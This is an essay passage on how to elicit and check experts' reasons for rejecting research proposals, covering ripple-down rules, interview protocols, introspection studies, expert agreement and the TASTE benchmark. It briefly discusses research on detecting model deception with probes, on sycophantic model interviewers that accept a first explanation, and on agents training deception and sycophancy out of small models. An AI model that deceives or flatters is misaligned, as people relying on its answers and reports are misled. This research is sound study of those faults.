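*Ripple-down rules* fit the senior researcher's reply better than the other methods because they begin with an expert rejecting something. They grew out of Garvan ES1, an expert system at the Garvan Institute in Sydney that from 1984 added clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports. The system was hard to maintain. Paul Compton and colleagues noticed that the experts there would make a recommendation on a case and, if asked, point to some features that supported it. They concluded that experts never explain how they reach a conclusion, but justify it in a way that fits the case in front of them. If that is right, the expert has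 no general rule to give an interviewer, and it makes more sense to ask how two particular cases differ.

In the procedure Richards describes, the system starts with a default conclusion that applies to every case. An expert checks the system's conclusion for each new case and, if it is wrong, supplies the correct one. The system then displays the *cornerstone case*, the earlier case that led an expert to write the rule that has just failed. The expert picks a feature that distinguishes the two cases, and the system uses it as the condition of a new rule, which it attaches to the old one as an exception. The system stores the new case as the new rule's cornerstone. In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes the old rule.

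Suppose the agent screens its ideas with such a system before sending them to the researcher. The default is "no view", and the only other rule is that a study that trains a probe on a model's internal activity is worth running. The rule's cornerstone is a study of plain factual statements, some true and some false, in which nobody told the model to lie. The system applies this rule and approves the lie-detector proposal, but the researcher rejects it. With both studies on the screen, the researcher has to say what separates them, and can't choose "It uses a probe" because both do. The researcher selects the fact that the true and false answers in the lie-detector proposal follow different instructions, and this becomes rule 2.

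The agent then adds the control described earlier, so that both kinds of answer follow the same instruction. Rule 1 applies to the new version and rule 2 doesn't, so the system approves it. Suppose the researcher rejects this version too. Since rule 1 produced the verdict, the system shows the study of factual statements again. This time the researcher points out that all the lies in the new data were instructed, and this becomes rule 3.

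Later, the agent proposes measuring how much the instructions distort a probe's scores, much as von Klinski and colleagues did. The study needs different instructions to do this, but the system rejects it under rule 2. The researcher overrules the system, this time comparing the study with the original lie-detector proposal. The researcher says the two differ in purpose, which gives the system an exception to an exception.

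| Rule | When the system checks it | Condition | Conclusion | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | None | No view | None |
| 1 | After rule 0 | The study trains a probe on internal activity | Worth running | Study of factual statements |
| 2 | If rule 1 applies | True and false answers follow different instructions | Not worth running | Original lie-detector proposal |
| 3 | If rule 1 applies but rule 2 doesn't | The data contain instructed lies and no others | Not worth running | Version with the control |
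| 4 | If rule 2 applies | The purpose is to measure the effect of the instructions | Worth running | Study of distorted scores |

The last rule that applies decides the verdict, and the conditions along the way explain it. Rule 4 doesn't affect ordinary lie-detector studies, which rule 2 still rejects. A general principle such as "never let the instruction give away the label" would also have rejected the useful study.

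Comparing the rejected proposal with a cornerstone case also gives some protection against surface cues. A cue that both cases share can't become the new condition, so the agent can't conclude that the researcher dislikes probes. But a cue found only in the rejected proposal still can. If the lie-detector study had also been the more expensive of the two, a researcher in a hurry could have selected cost, and the system would have accepted it. The procedure guarantees only that the selected feature separates the two cases, and that feature may not be why the researcher rejected the proposal.

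The expert can also select only features that someone has recorded. Laboratory results come as numbers in named fields, but a research proposal is prose. Richards says that a knowledge engineer will probably have to help decide at the start which attributes the cases should have. If nobody had recorded who told the model to lie, the researcher could not have built rule 3. A language model could perhaps fill this gap by checking each proposal for any feature the researcher types in, though it would sometimes misread a proposal.

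Compton's group and others later extended the method in two ways that would help with research proposals. The original method allowed only one conclusion per case, while *multiple classification* ripple-down rules allow several, so a proposal could receive separate objections to its data and its cost. Another extension records the range of features seen with each conclusion and warns when a new case falls outside that range. The warning could prompt the agent to consult the researcher instead of relying on the rules.

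### Results from the pathology laboratories

When Compton's group rebuilt Garvan ES1 with ripple-down rules, they could add about ten rules an hour, up from two a day. The first system of this kind in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from about 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* gives its history. It started with about 200 rules and grew to about 2,000, all built by a junior doctor in the department. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using it because a new information system couldn't exchange cases with it.

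Pacific Knowledge Systems turned the method into a product. Its customers' pathologists write their own rules after a few days of training, and the median time to add one is a minute or two. One knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, for a total of roughly 100 hours at most. In traditional systems, adding a rule took longer as the system grew, because the engineer had to check for conflicts with existing rules. Richards reports no such slowdown with this method, even with thousands of rules.

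These figures come largely from the company and from people close to it (Compton owns a small share), but it is plausible that corrections take so little time. As *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* explains, a pathologist who wants to correct a comment has already spotted the feature that makes it wrong and only has to select it. A researcher who senses that a plan is bad but can't say why has no feature to select. Seeing an accepted study next to the rejected one might bring the feature to mind, but this would probably take longer than a minute.

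Speed also doesn't show whether the rules are correct. The most relevant evidence comes from IBM, where researchers used several methods to clean up street addresses in India. Ripple-down rules did about as well as two machine-learning methods and a commercial tool on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data, and much better on addresses from the whole of India. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* suggests that the rules reflected an understanding of what an address should be, whereas the learned models relied on statistics. One project on addresses can't settle the matter for research proposals, but a good stated reason should likewise still work where the old surface cues no longer apply.

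### Letting the questioner decide when to stop

Language models can learn from ordinary prose, so an interviewer no longer has to force an expert's answers into if-then rules. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes an interview designed to produce *chain-of-thought* data, written-out steps of reasoning that developers can use to train a model. A domain expert, C, talks through a single decision with a questioner, B, who knows enough to follow but not enough to fill in the gaps. Someone then transcribes the recording and removes the small talk, but keeps the hesitations and changes of mind.

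Zou and Xu turned to conversations after a more rigid scheme failed, and fine-tuned a small model on the transcripts (*Creative Quality Alignment*, 2026). They had first asked people to score passages of fiction on six main dimensions, each with subdivisions. The annotators could tell that a paragraph didn't work as a whole, but they couldn't trace the failure to any one subdivision, and forcing them to choose distorted their judgement. A form that makes the senior researcher tick "data", "cost" or "relevance" could easily do the same.

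In the BC Protocol, B decides when a conversation is over. Experts tend to skip steps that seem obvious to them, so if C decided, the conversation would end soonest where the judgement felt most obvious. For example, a researcher who thinks it's obvious that the instruction gives away the label would stop before saying so. B should stop when no new questions arise and further pressing would only make C invent justifications. Zou and Xu admit that this puts a heavy burden on B, who can leave the unspoken step hidden by stopping too early or add false reasoning to the transcript by going on too long.

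B's strongest tool is the *counterfactual probe*, a question that changes something C has assumed but not mentioned. B waits for a natural pause and asks at most one such question about each stretch of reasoning. In the lie-detector case, B might ask, "What if nobody had told the model to lie, and it had lied anyway?" This is a spoken contrast case that takes the researcher a few seconds to answer, whereas a revised proposal has to be written and read. But the researcher is only predicting their own verdict, and they might judge the actual proposal differently.

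Zou and Xu tested the protocol on judgements about fiction, with themselves as B and C. They compared 20 pieces of reasoning from their conversations against 20 that C had written alone on the same topics. Three language models from different companies scored every piece from 1 to 5 without being told which method had produced it.

| What the models scored | Conversation | Writing alone | p-value |
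|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of live reasoning, such as hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 | < 0.001 |
| Information for its length | 3.02 | 4.07 | < 0.001 |
| Completeness of the steps | 2.91 | 2.63 | 0.26 |
| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.86 |
| Use of counterfactuals | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.10 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were really equivalent.)

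The large difference in the first row follows almost directly from the design, since the transcribers deliberately kept the hesitations that the models were meant to detect. The fourth row matters more for finding out why an expert rejected something, and it shows no benefit from the questioner. Zou and Xu suggest that the scoring models may have counted a piece of jargon as a premise made explicit, and that a questioner trained in counterfactual probes would do better. Both are possible, but their experiment can't show that either is true. It also included only one pair of people, so it can't show whether the protocol would work for anyone else.

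The method at least takes little time. The two sessions that produced all 20 pieces of reasoning from the conversations took about three hours in total, or roughly nine minutes per piece. At that rate, a senior researcher could discuss a few important rejections a week, though not all forty proposals in a pile.

### Language models as interviewers

A language model could take B's place and interview many experts at once. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of this, called GATE (generative active task elicitation), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. Their model asked people open-ended questions or invented borderline cases for them to judge, then used the answers to predict what they wanted. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote or examples they labelled unaided. But the tasks, such as recommending articles, called for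 personal preferences, which people can usually state more easily than the reasons for a professional judgement.

More recent methods, such as BED-LLM, choose better questions. But BED-LLM's gains came in Twenty Questions, where the player can recognise the correct answer at the end. An interview about a rejection has no such check, because the researcher may accept a plausible reason that wasn't the real one. *Expert Mind*, a system for the energy sector, builds on the older techniques. It captures knowledge through think-aloud sessions and structured interviews, and stores it in a form that a language model can search.

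A model has some of the qualities that Zou and Xu look for in B. It can use the vocabulary of most fields, and experts need not feel embarrassed about explaining basic things to it. But B's essential quality is a readiness to doubt an answer that sounds complete, and a sycophantic model would tend to accept the researcher's first explanation. A developer could instead set a numerical stopping rule, so that the model keeps asking questions until none is expected to yield much information. The real reason for the rejection may not be among the model's hypotheses, so before finishing, the model should also ask whether the researcher would accept a version that fixed the stated problem.

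## Whether the reasons experts give are the real ones

Suppose the senior researcher says that the instruction to lie gives away the label. The researcher is sincere, and earlier probes scored poorly on answers that shared an instruction, which suggests that the fault is real. But it might not be why the researcher rejected the proposal. The researcher may have read three bad probing studies that morning, or read this proposal last out of forty, and found the fault only when the agent asked for one. Psychologists have studied sincere but mistaken explanations since the 1970s, mostly with students, shoppers and online workers, so their results don't transfer directly to experts.

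### Explanations that miss the cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

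Nisbett and Wilson think people can't observe what causes their judgements, so when asked for a reason, they report what would plausibly lead someone to make such a choice. Another of their experiments supports this more directly. They had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This had no detectable effect on the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so those who had read it judged its influence no better than an outsider could.

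People can also mistake an effect of their judgement for its cause. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview in which a teacher with a European accent acted either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found the teacher's accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating and said these had made them like the teacher less, but the dislike had come first. A reviewer could easily take a dislike to a research proposal in its opening paragraph, judge the methods harshly as a result, and then name the methods as the reason for the dislike.

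On this theory, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. "The instruction gives away the label" is both, so the researcher would probably report it if it was the cause. But the researcher might give the same reason even if the real cause was the proposal's place in the pile, which is neither noticeable nor plausible.

The stockings experiment has weaknesses, and Nisbett and Wilson admit several of them. They looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The stockings were also identical, so there was no real difference in quality to notice, whereas research proposals differ in many ways that matter. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical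 readings of the experiment mistake what introspection is supposed to report. For instance, a shopper who mentions the softness of the fabric may be correctly reporting what she noticed, even if it didn't determine her choice.

### Defending a choice one did not make

The stockings experiment shows an error across a group, but can't show which shoppers were wrong about themselves. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual errors. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, and asked the person to explain the choice.

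People noticed at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%). Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to 26% at most. Some people explained their supposed choice by citing features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

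Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed and were too polite to object, though those interviews were themselves self-reports. The effect also appears outside judgements of faces. Hall (2010) secretly switched samples of jam and tea after people had chosen between them, and the participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions.

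People explained swapped choices with about as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones. An agent therefore shouldn't treat a fluent, specific answer as a sign that the researcher has given the real reason. The results don't establish that people also invent most of their ordinary explanations, a more radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention. A person might remember the reason for a real choice and invent one for a swapped choice, and sound the same both times.

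### Choice blindness in preference labelling

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with the kind of task that produces preference pairs for training language models. Wu recruited 50 participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. All were fluent in English and had approval rates of at least 95%. Each read 20 short conversations with an AI system and chose the better of two responses to each. Wu drew the pairs from a set of 300, taken from a public dataset that developers use to train reward models.

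After ten of their choices, each participant saw a page with a single response, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected as better, and had to explain why they had selected it. Six of these pages showed the response they had chosen, and four showed the one they had rejected, which made 200 swapped trials in all. The page didn't show whether the response had been A or B, and participants couldn't look back at the pair.

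Participants objected in 18 of the 200 trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four swaps. In the trials without an objection, the explanations fell into three groups.

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
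| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had turned down | 42 | 21.0% |
| Wrote something too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

One conversation was about why Lucifer is known as the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the other answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate, and gave the brightness as the reason for the choice.

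Only the 42 trials in the third row, 23% of the undetected swaps, are clear cases of people defending a response they had rejected. That is much less alarming than 91%. In the 69 trials above that row, part of the original judgement survived, although a reason can fit the chosen response without having caused the choice. Some participants also noticed more than they said at the time, since nine who never objected to a swap described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end. The boundaries between the groups are a little uncertain, because language models did the initial sorting of the explanations and a second round of review moved 13 of them out of the third group.

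The experiment shows that a written reason can have little connection to the choice it is supposed to explain, which matters most to developers who want to train on the reasons as well as the choices. The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because nobody secretly swaps the responses in ordinary labelling.

Wu's participants were not experts judging work in their own field. They read unfamiliar text, and their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of them may have had no firm preference to remember. Wu cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps at the time. A researcher with strong views about lie detectors would surely notice if the agent thanked them for approving the proposal, but might be less likely to notice if it confused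 their objection with a similar one.

### When giving reasons changes the judgement

Explaining a judgement can also make it worse. The best-known experiment on this, in Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with trained experts' ratings. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), compared with 0.11 for those who had.

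One explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then revise their opinion to match. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that the new opinion could be better informed, but they think the change often does harm because people tend to form satisfactory preferences when they aren't asked for reasons. A researcher who has to justify every rejection might start rejecting proposals for faults that are easy to describe, such as small samples, and stop acting on well-founded unease about the whole design.

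In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raise several doubts about the jam experiment. Most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have relied on poor memories of the taste. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', though the group was too small to settle anything. The students' ratings also matched the reasons they wrote, so they did know what they were basing those ratings on.

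Attempts to show that people decide better without thinking have largely failed. In one early experiment, 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after a few minutes of solving anagrams, compared with 25% of those who spent the time thinking about the cars. Many researchers could not reproduce the effect, and a study of almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction in any condition it tested. Newell and Shanks take these results as grounds for abandoning the theory that unconscious thought makes better decisions. The results don't refute Wilson and Schooler's separate claim that writing down reasons can spoil a judgement. But the evidence for that claim is weaker than its fame suggests, and the people whose judgement suffered were students. Expert tasters have words for subtle differences in flavour, so explaining their judgements may distort them less.

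### Conditions for a reliable report

The main reply to Nisbett and Wilson came from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argue that people can report information they attended to if they are asked soon afterwards what they remember of a particular occasion. False reports arise when people have to infer an answer, either because they are asked about something they never attended to or because a general "why" question invites a theory. They also object that Nisbett and Wilson collected many failures without working out when reports fail.

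In one experiment they cite, people sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement. The reason was consistent with the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But people were consciously trying out simple rules, which are easier to report than a dislike of a research plan. Another of their examples is closer to an interview about a rejection. A boy playing a wheel-of-fortune game had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said, accurately, that he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a wrong description.

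The two sides agree on a good deal. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to. They also say their studies don't rule out accurate reports from people who are interrupted mid-judgement or coached to watch their own thinking, which is close to what happens in a think-aloud session. Ericsson and Simon accept that people asked afterwards about their motives did no better than observers at naming what had influenced them.

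Newell and Shanks go further in defending self-knowledge. Their book *Open Minded*, which Dewey reviews in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, argues that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails to replicate. If they are right, experts may be able to report more than Polanyi thought.

Experts have learned which features to look at and what to call them, which helps them explain their judgements, but long practice also makes those judgements more automatic and so harder to report. In a word-learning experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, people who went on practising a list after mastering it were less likely to mention the associations that had helped them learn it. By that logic, an expert would find it harder to explain a rejection made in ten seconds than a decision that took an hour of thought. The agent could get more reliable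 reasons by asking about the proposals that made the researcher hesitate.

### Reasons that change as the expert sees more

An expert may give an accurate reason and later stop holding it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which nine people who build products with language models used a tool called EvalGen to check a model's lists of the people, companies and other entities named in tweets. They wrote or approved criteria for a good list and marked lists as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for automatic tests that agreed with their marks.

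Marking the outputs changed the users' criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine users wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of mistake they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the lists broke this rule, they wanted to require only that *most* entries be proper nouns. Several users went back to change their earlier marks. One instead twice marked an output as bad, without thinking it was, to be consistent.

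More time might not have helped. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong.

Later work found that domain experts' criteria drift too. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked specialists in nutrition and maths teaching, and ordinary users of such advice, to write criteria after reading only the prompt and again after reading a model's answer. The experts wrote many of their fact-based criteria on reading the prompt, before any output could influence them. After seeing the answers, experts, ordinary users and language models all wrote criteria about features of those answers, so the three sets became more alike. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement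 in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a study of a team building a chatbot, experts made their criteria more descriptive as they reviewed them, and then disagreed with some of an LLM judge's scores.

Drift can mean that the expert has learned something. The researcher in the ripple-down rules example objected to data in which the instruction predicts the label, then improved the objection by making an exception for studies that measure this effect. The change from "all proper nouns" to "most" looks more like getting used to a weak model. In both cases the earlier reason was sincere and may well have driven the earlier verdicts. An agent that stores reasons without dates would find them contradictory and might wrongly conclude that some were false.

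### Checking a stated reason

The order of the questions offers some protection. The agent should record the verdict, ask for the reason straight away, and only then show the researcher its own four candidate reasons, a repaired proposal or a competing one. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgements by what seems plausible, and a list of candidates supplies plausible causes. Wu recommends instead that people state their criteria before they commit to a choice. That would suit slow, deliberate reviews, but the jam experiment is a reason for caution when a judgement's value lies in a quick impression. Because of criteria drift, the agent should ask again after the researcher has seen the alternatives, and keep both answers.

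When the agent tries contrast cases, it should vary both the stated fault and things the researcher never mentioned, such as the name of the laboratory or a proposal's place in the pile, as the stockings experiment did with position. People may repeat an earlier verdict just to be consistent, so it's better to include the altered version in a later batch than to present it right away.

The agent can also resubmit some rejected proposals unchanged after a few weeks. This measures how consistent the researcher is, which the agent had to guess when it calculated the effect of the control. If the researcher accepts one in five of these proposals the second time, the agent should replace its guess of 0.1 with 0.2, and acceptance of the repaired version then raises the probability of the leading reason to 0.75 instead of 0.86. If the researcher rejects a proposal again but gives a different reason,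 that is a warning that the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Hearing the same reason twice proves little, though, because a shopper who believes that fabric determines her choices would probably say so again next month.

The most demanding check is whether the reason predicts verdicts the researcher hasn't given yet. The agent could give the stated reason to a colleague who knows nothing else about the researcher, or to a language model, and ask for predictions on the next 40 proposals. Accuracy alone can mislead, because if the researcher rejects 30 of the 40, someone who always predicts rejection will be right 75% of the time. The stated reason should also predict better than a rival reason. The *Rabbit, Run* experiment suggests using whatever an outsider would have guessed, which here might be "this researcher dislikes probes". Suppose the two reasons lead to different predictions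 for ten of the proposals, and the stated reason is right about eight of those. If both were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the stated reason would occur about 5.5% of the time. This is decent evidence for an afternoon's work, though the stated reason could still be a surface cue, which only a contrast case would reveal.

A reason that fails these checks may still be a good criticism. The researcher may have rejected the lie-detector proposal because it came last in a long pile, then looked for a fault when asked why and found a real one. Training on that explanation could still help a model learn to find flaws in research proposals, but it would mislead a model meant to predict this researcher's verdicts.

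## Which expert intuitions are worth passing on

Suppose the contrast cases show that the senior researcher rejected the lie-detector proposal because they think instructed lies differ from lies a model chooses to tell. The agent has found the real reason, but the researcher could still be wrong. Luikham's results suggest that the difference matters little for detecting deception. A model trained on this researcher's verdicts would learn their mistakes along with their insights, so the developer has to decide how far to trust the researcher's intuition before training on it.

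### When to trust an intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when professional intuition is trustworthy. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

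"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings back a stored pattern that supplies the answer. Two conditions must hold for the answer to be any good. First, the environment must be regular, meaning that cues the expert can observe reliably predict what happens later. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback.

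Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers went over specific cases with them and identified a range of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues, which became the basis of a training programme. A developer would hope to do the same with a researcher's rejections, but the nurses had the advantage of blood tests that soon showed whether they were right.

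Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's future price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so made his predictions come true. Rejections carry a milder version of this risk. An expert who turns down a good proposal rarely learns that it was good, because nobody carries it out, so the expert's record looks better than it is.

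The expert's confidence doesn't show whether an intuition is worth passing on either. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy, and they can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. Expertise is also usually *fractionated*, meaning a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job but not others. For example, an auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable may be poor at noticing signs of fraud. The developer should therefore ask about each kind of judgement separately, since a researcher may be excellent at recognising confounded data but poor at predicting which results will matter in five years.

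### Research, code review and chemistry

Research results seem to follow some patterns that researchers have not learned. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked 25 specialists in language processing which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Even the best specialist on each topic, picked with hindsight, averaged 60.0%.

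The specialists agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The specialists' agreement is therefore weak evidence of shared knowledge, and an agent that treated a consensus of five researchers as the truth would have learned very little about which ideas work.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar 77.1% for a much smaller model. Past results therefore contain usable cues, though some may be specific to published papers, since the first model's accuracy was 63.6% on unpublished ideas. These results fit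 Kahneman and Klein's view that where cues are weak, an algorithm can beat people by finding them and applying them consistently.

These experiments are a slightly unfair test of the senior researcher's judgement, because the researcher had to spot a serious flaw in one proposal rather than choose between two methods that both worked well enough to appear in a paper. But feedback on such rejections is rare, and it is slow because studies take months.

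Code reviewers get better feedback, at least on some questions. A maintainer learns within minutes whether a change breaks a test, but may wait years to learn whether a design was hard to maintain. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a test of how consistent maintainers' decisions are. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without being told who or what had written them. They would have merged only 68%. On average they rated the patches about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many rejections probably concerned finishing touches. The setting was artificial, with old code and none of the usual automatic checks, and the projects' standards may have changed since the original merges. Even so, one competent maintainer's rejection is weak evidence that another would have rejected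 the same patch.

*Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* describes how medicinal chemists develop their intuition over careers spent choosing which compounds to make and test next. Each round gives them feedback only on the compounds they chose. Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (*Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, 2012) asked 19 chemists to pick promising starting points from about 4,000 small molecules, then built statistical models of each chemist's choices. For 15 of the 19, a standard model scored above 0.7 on the scale used earlier for probes, where 0.5 is chance, so most chemists were fairly consistent in their own choices.

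The chemists were much less consistent with each other. They tended to look at the same properties but wanted different values. For instance, one chemist favoured molecules with one or two unfused rings, and another disfavoured them. When they did agree, it was mostly about which molecules were undesirable, which is mildly encouraging for learning from rejections. Earlier studies that Kutchukian and colleagues cite found that chemists agreed more about how easy a compound would be to make than about how drug-like it was. Feedback could explain the difference, since a chemist soon finds out whether a synthesis works but may wait years to learn whether the compound makes a good drug.

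### Agreement among AI safety researchers

Verdicts on AI safety proposals can rarely be checked against an outcome, so for the TASTE benchmark, published in August 2026, Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers agreed. They started with 93 human-written proposals for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. The final set had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

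Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four working on each question. Each researcher first scored alone, rating the three proposals from 1 to 5 and their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the *other* pair, who had not heard the same discussion. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

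| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

The causes of the researchers' disagreements suggest why discussion alone did not help. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements from the transcripts by their main cause. About a third came from misreading the proposal (17%), confusing text (6%) or not knowing about earlier work (9%), all of which a conversation can clear up. Another 44% came from different expectations about the facts or different priorities. A pair that discusses those may settle on one partner's view, but the other pair may settle on a different one. Researchers who have cleared up a misunderstanding have good reason to feel sure afterwards, while those who just gave way to a partner may not. This would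 explain why strong confidence meant more after the discussion than before it.

Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, compared with 59% for strongly confident judgements before discussion, so the conversation seems to have added information that the scores lacked. However, the 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons and may be quite inaccurate.

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues paired proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. They limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs, and estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. Many pairs combine proposals from different questions, and often no single outside researcher had scored both, so the estimate combines scores from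 different people. They also made a more conventional calculation, which gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The best model they tested chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time.

The filters remove most of the difficult judgements. Only 50 of the 135 proposals remain, and the researchers who supplied the labels had scored 42 of those at 3 or lower, where 5 is the standard of an experienced full-time researcher. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a model can tell weak proposals from passable ones, and is less useful for testing whether it can tell good ones from excellent ones. It also depends heavily on a few people, since one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, that researcher and two others supplied 79, and four supplied none. Feeling sure is not a sign of skill, so some of those four may have been the more careful judges.

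Filtering for confidence still makes sense if the aim is to collect labels that other researchers would accept. It can't show that the preferred proposals would have produced better research, because nobody carried them out. Baig and colleagues recommend asking future participants only about their narrower specialities, which would also help with fractionated expertise.

### How much expert guidance adds

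Even a good intuition may not be worth passing on if a model does just as well without it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), an Anthropic study also from August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, out of small models. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. It could then try again, using what the other agents had found.

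For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these faults spent up to eight hours each developing their own methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage, since their winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. In a better test of the value of guidance, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human idea each and another 30 from whatever the agents chose. Both sets reached similar scores.

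The agents given a human idea could abandon it after a fair trial, and an agent that can test dozens of methods may soon lose any advantage from a good start. The other agents could do without one expert's suggestion about where to begin, but they still had human knowledge because they had read the same survey. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents' score dropped from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement, though the researchers ran each version only once.

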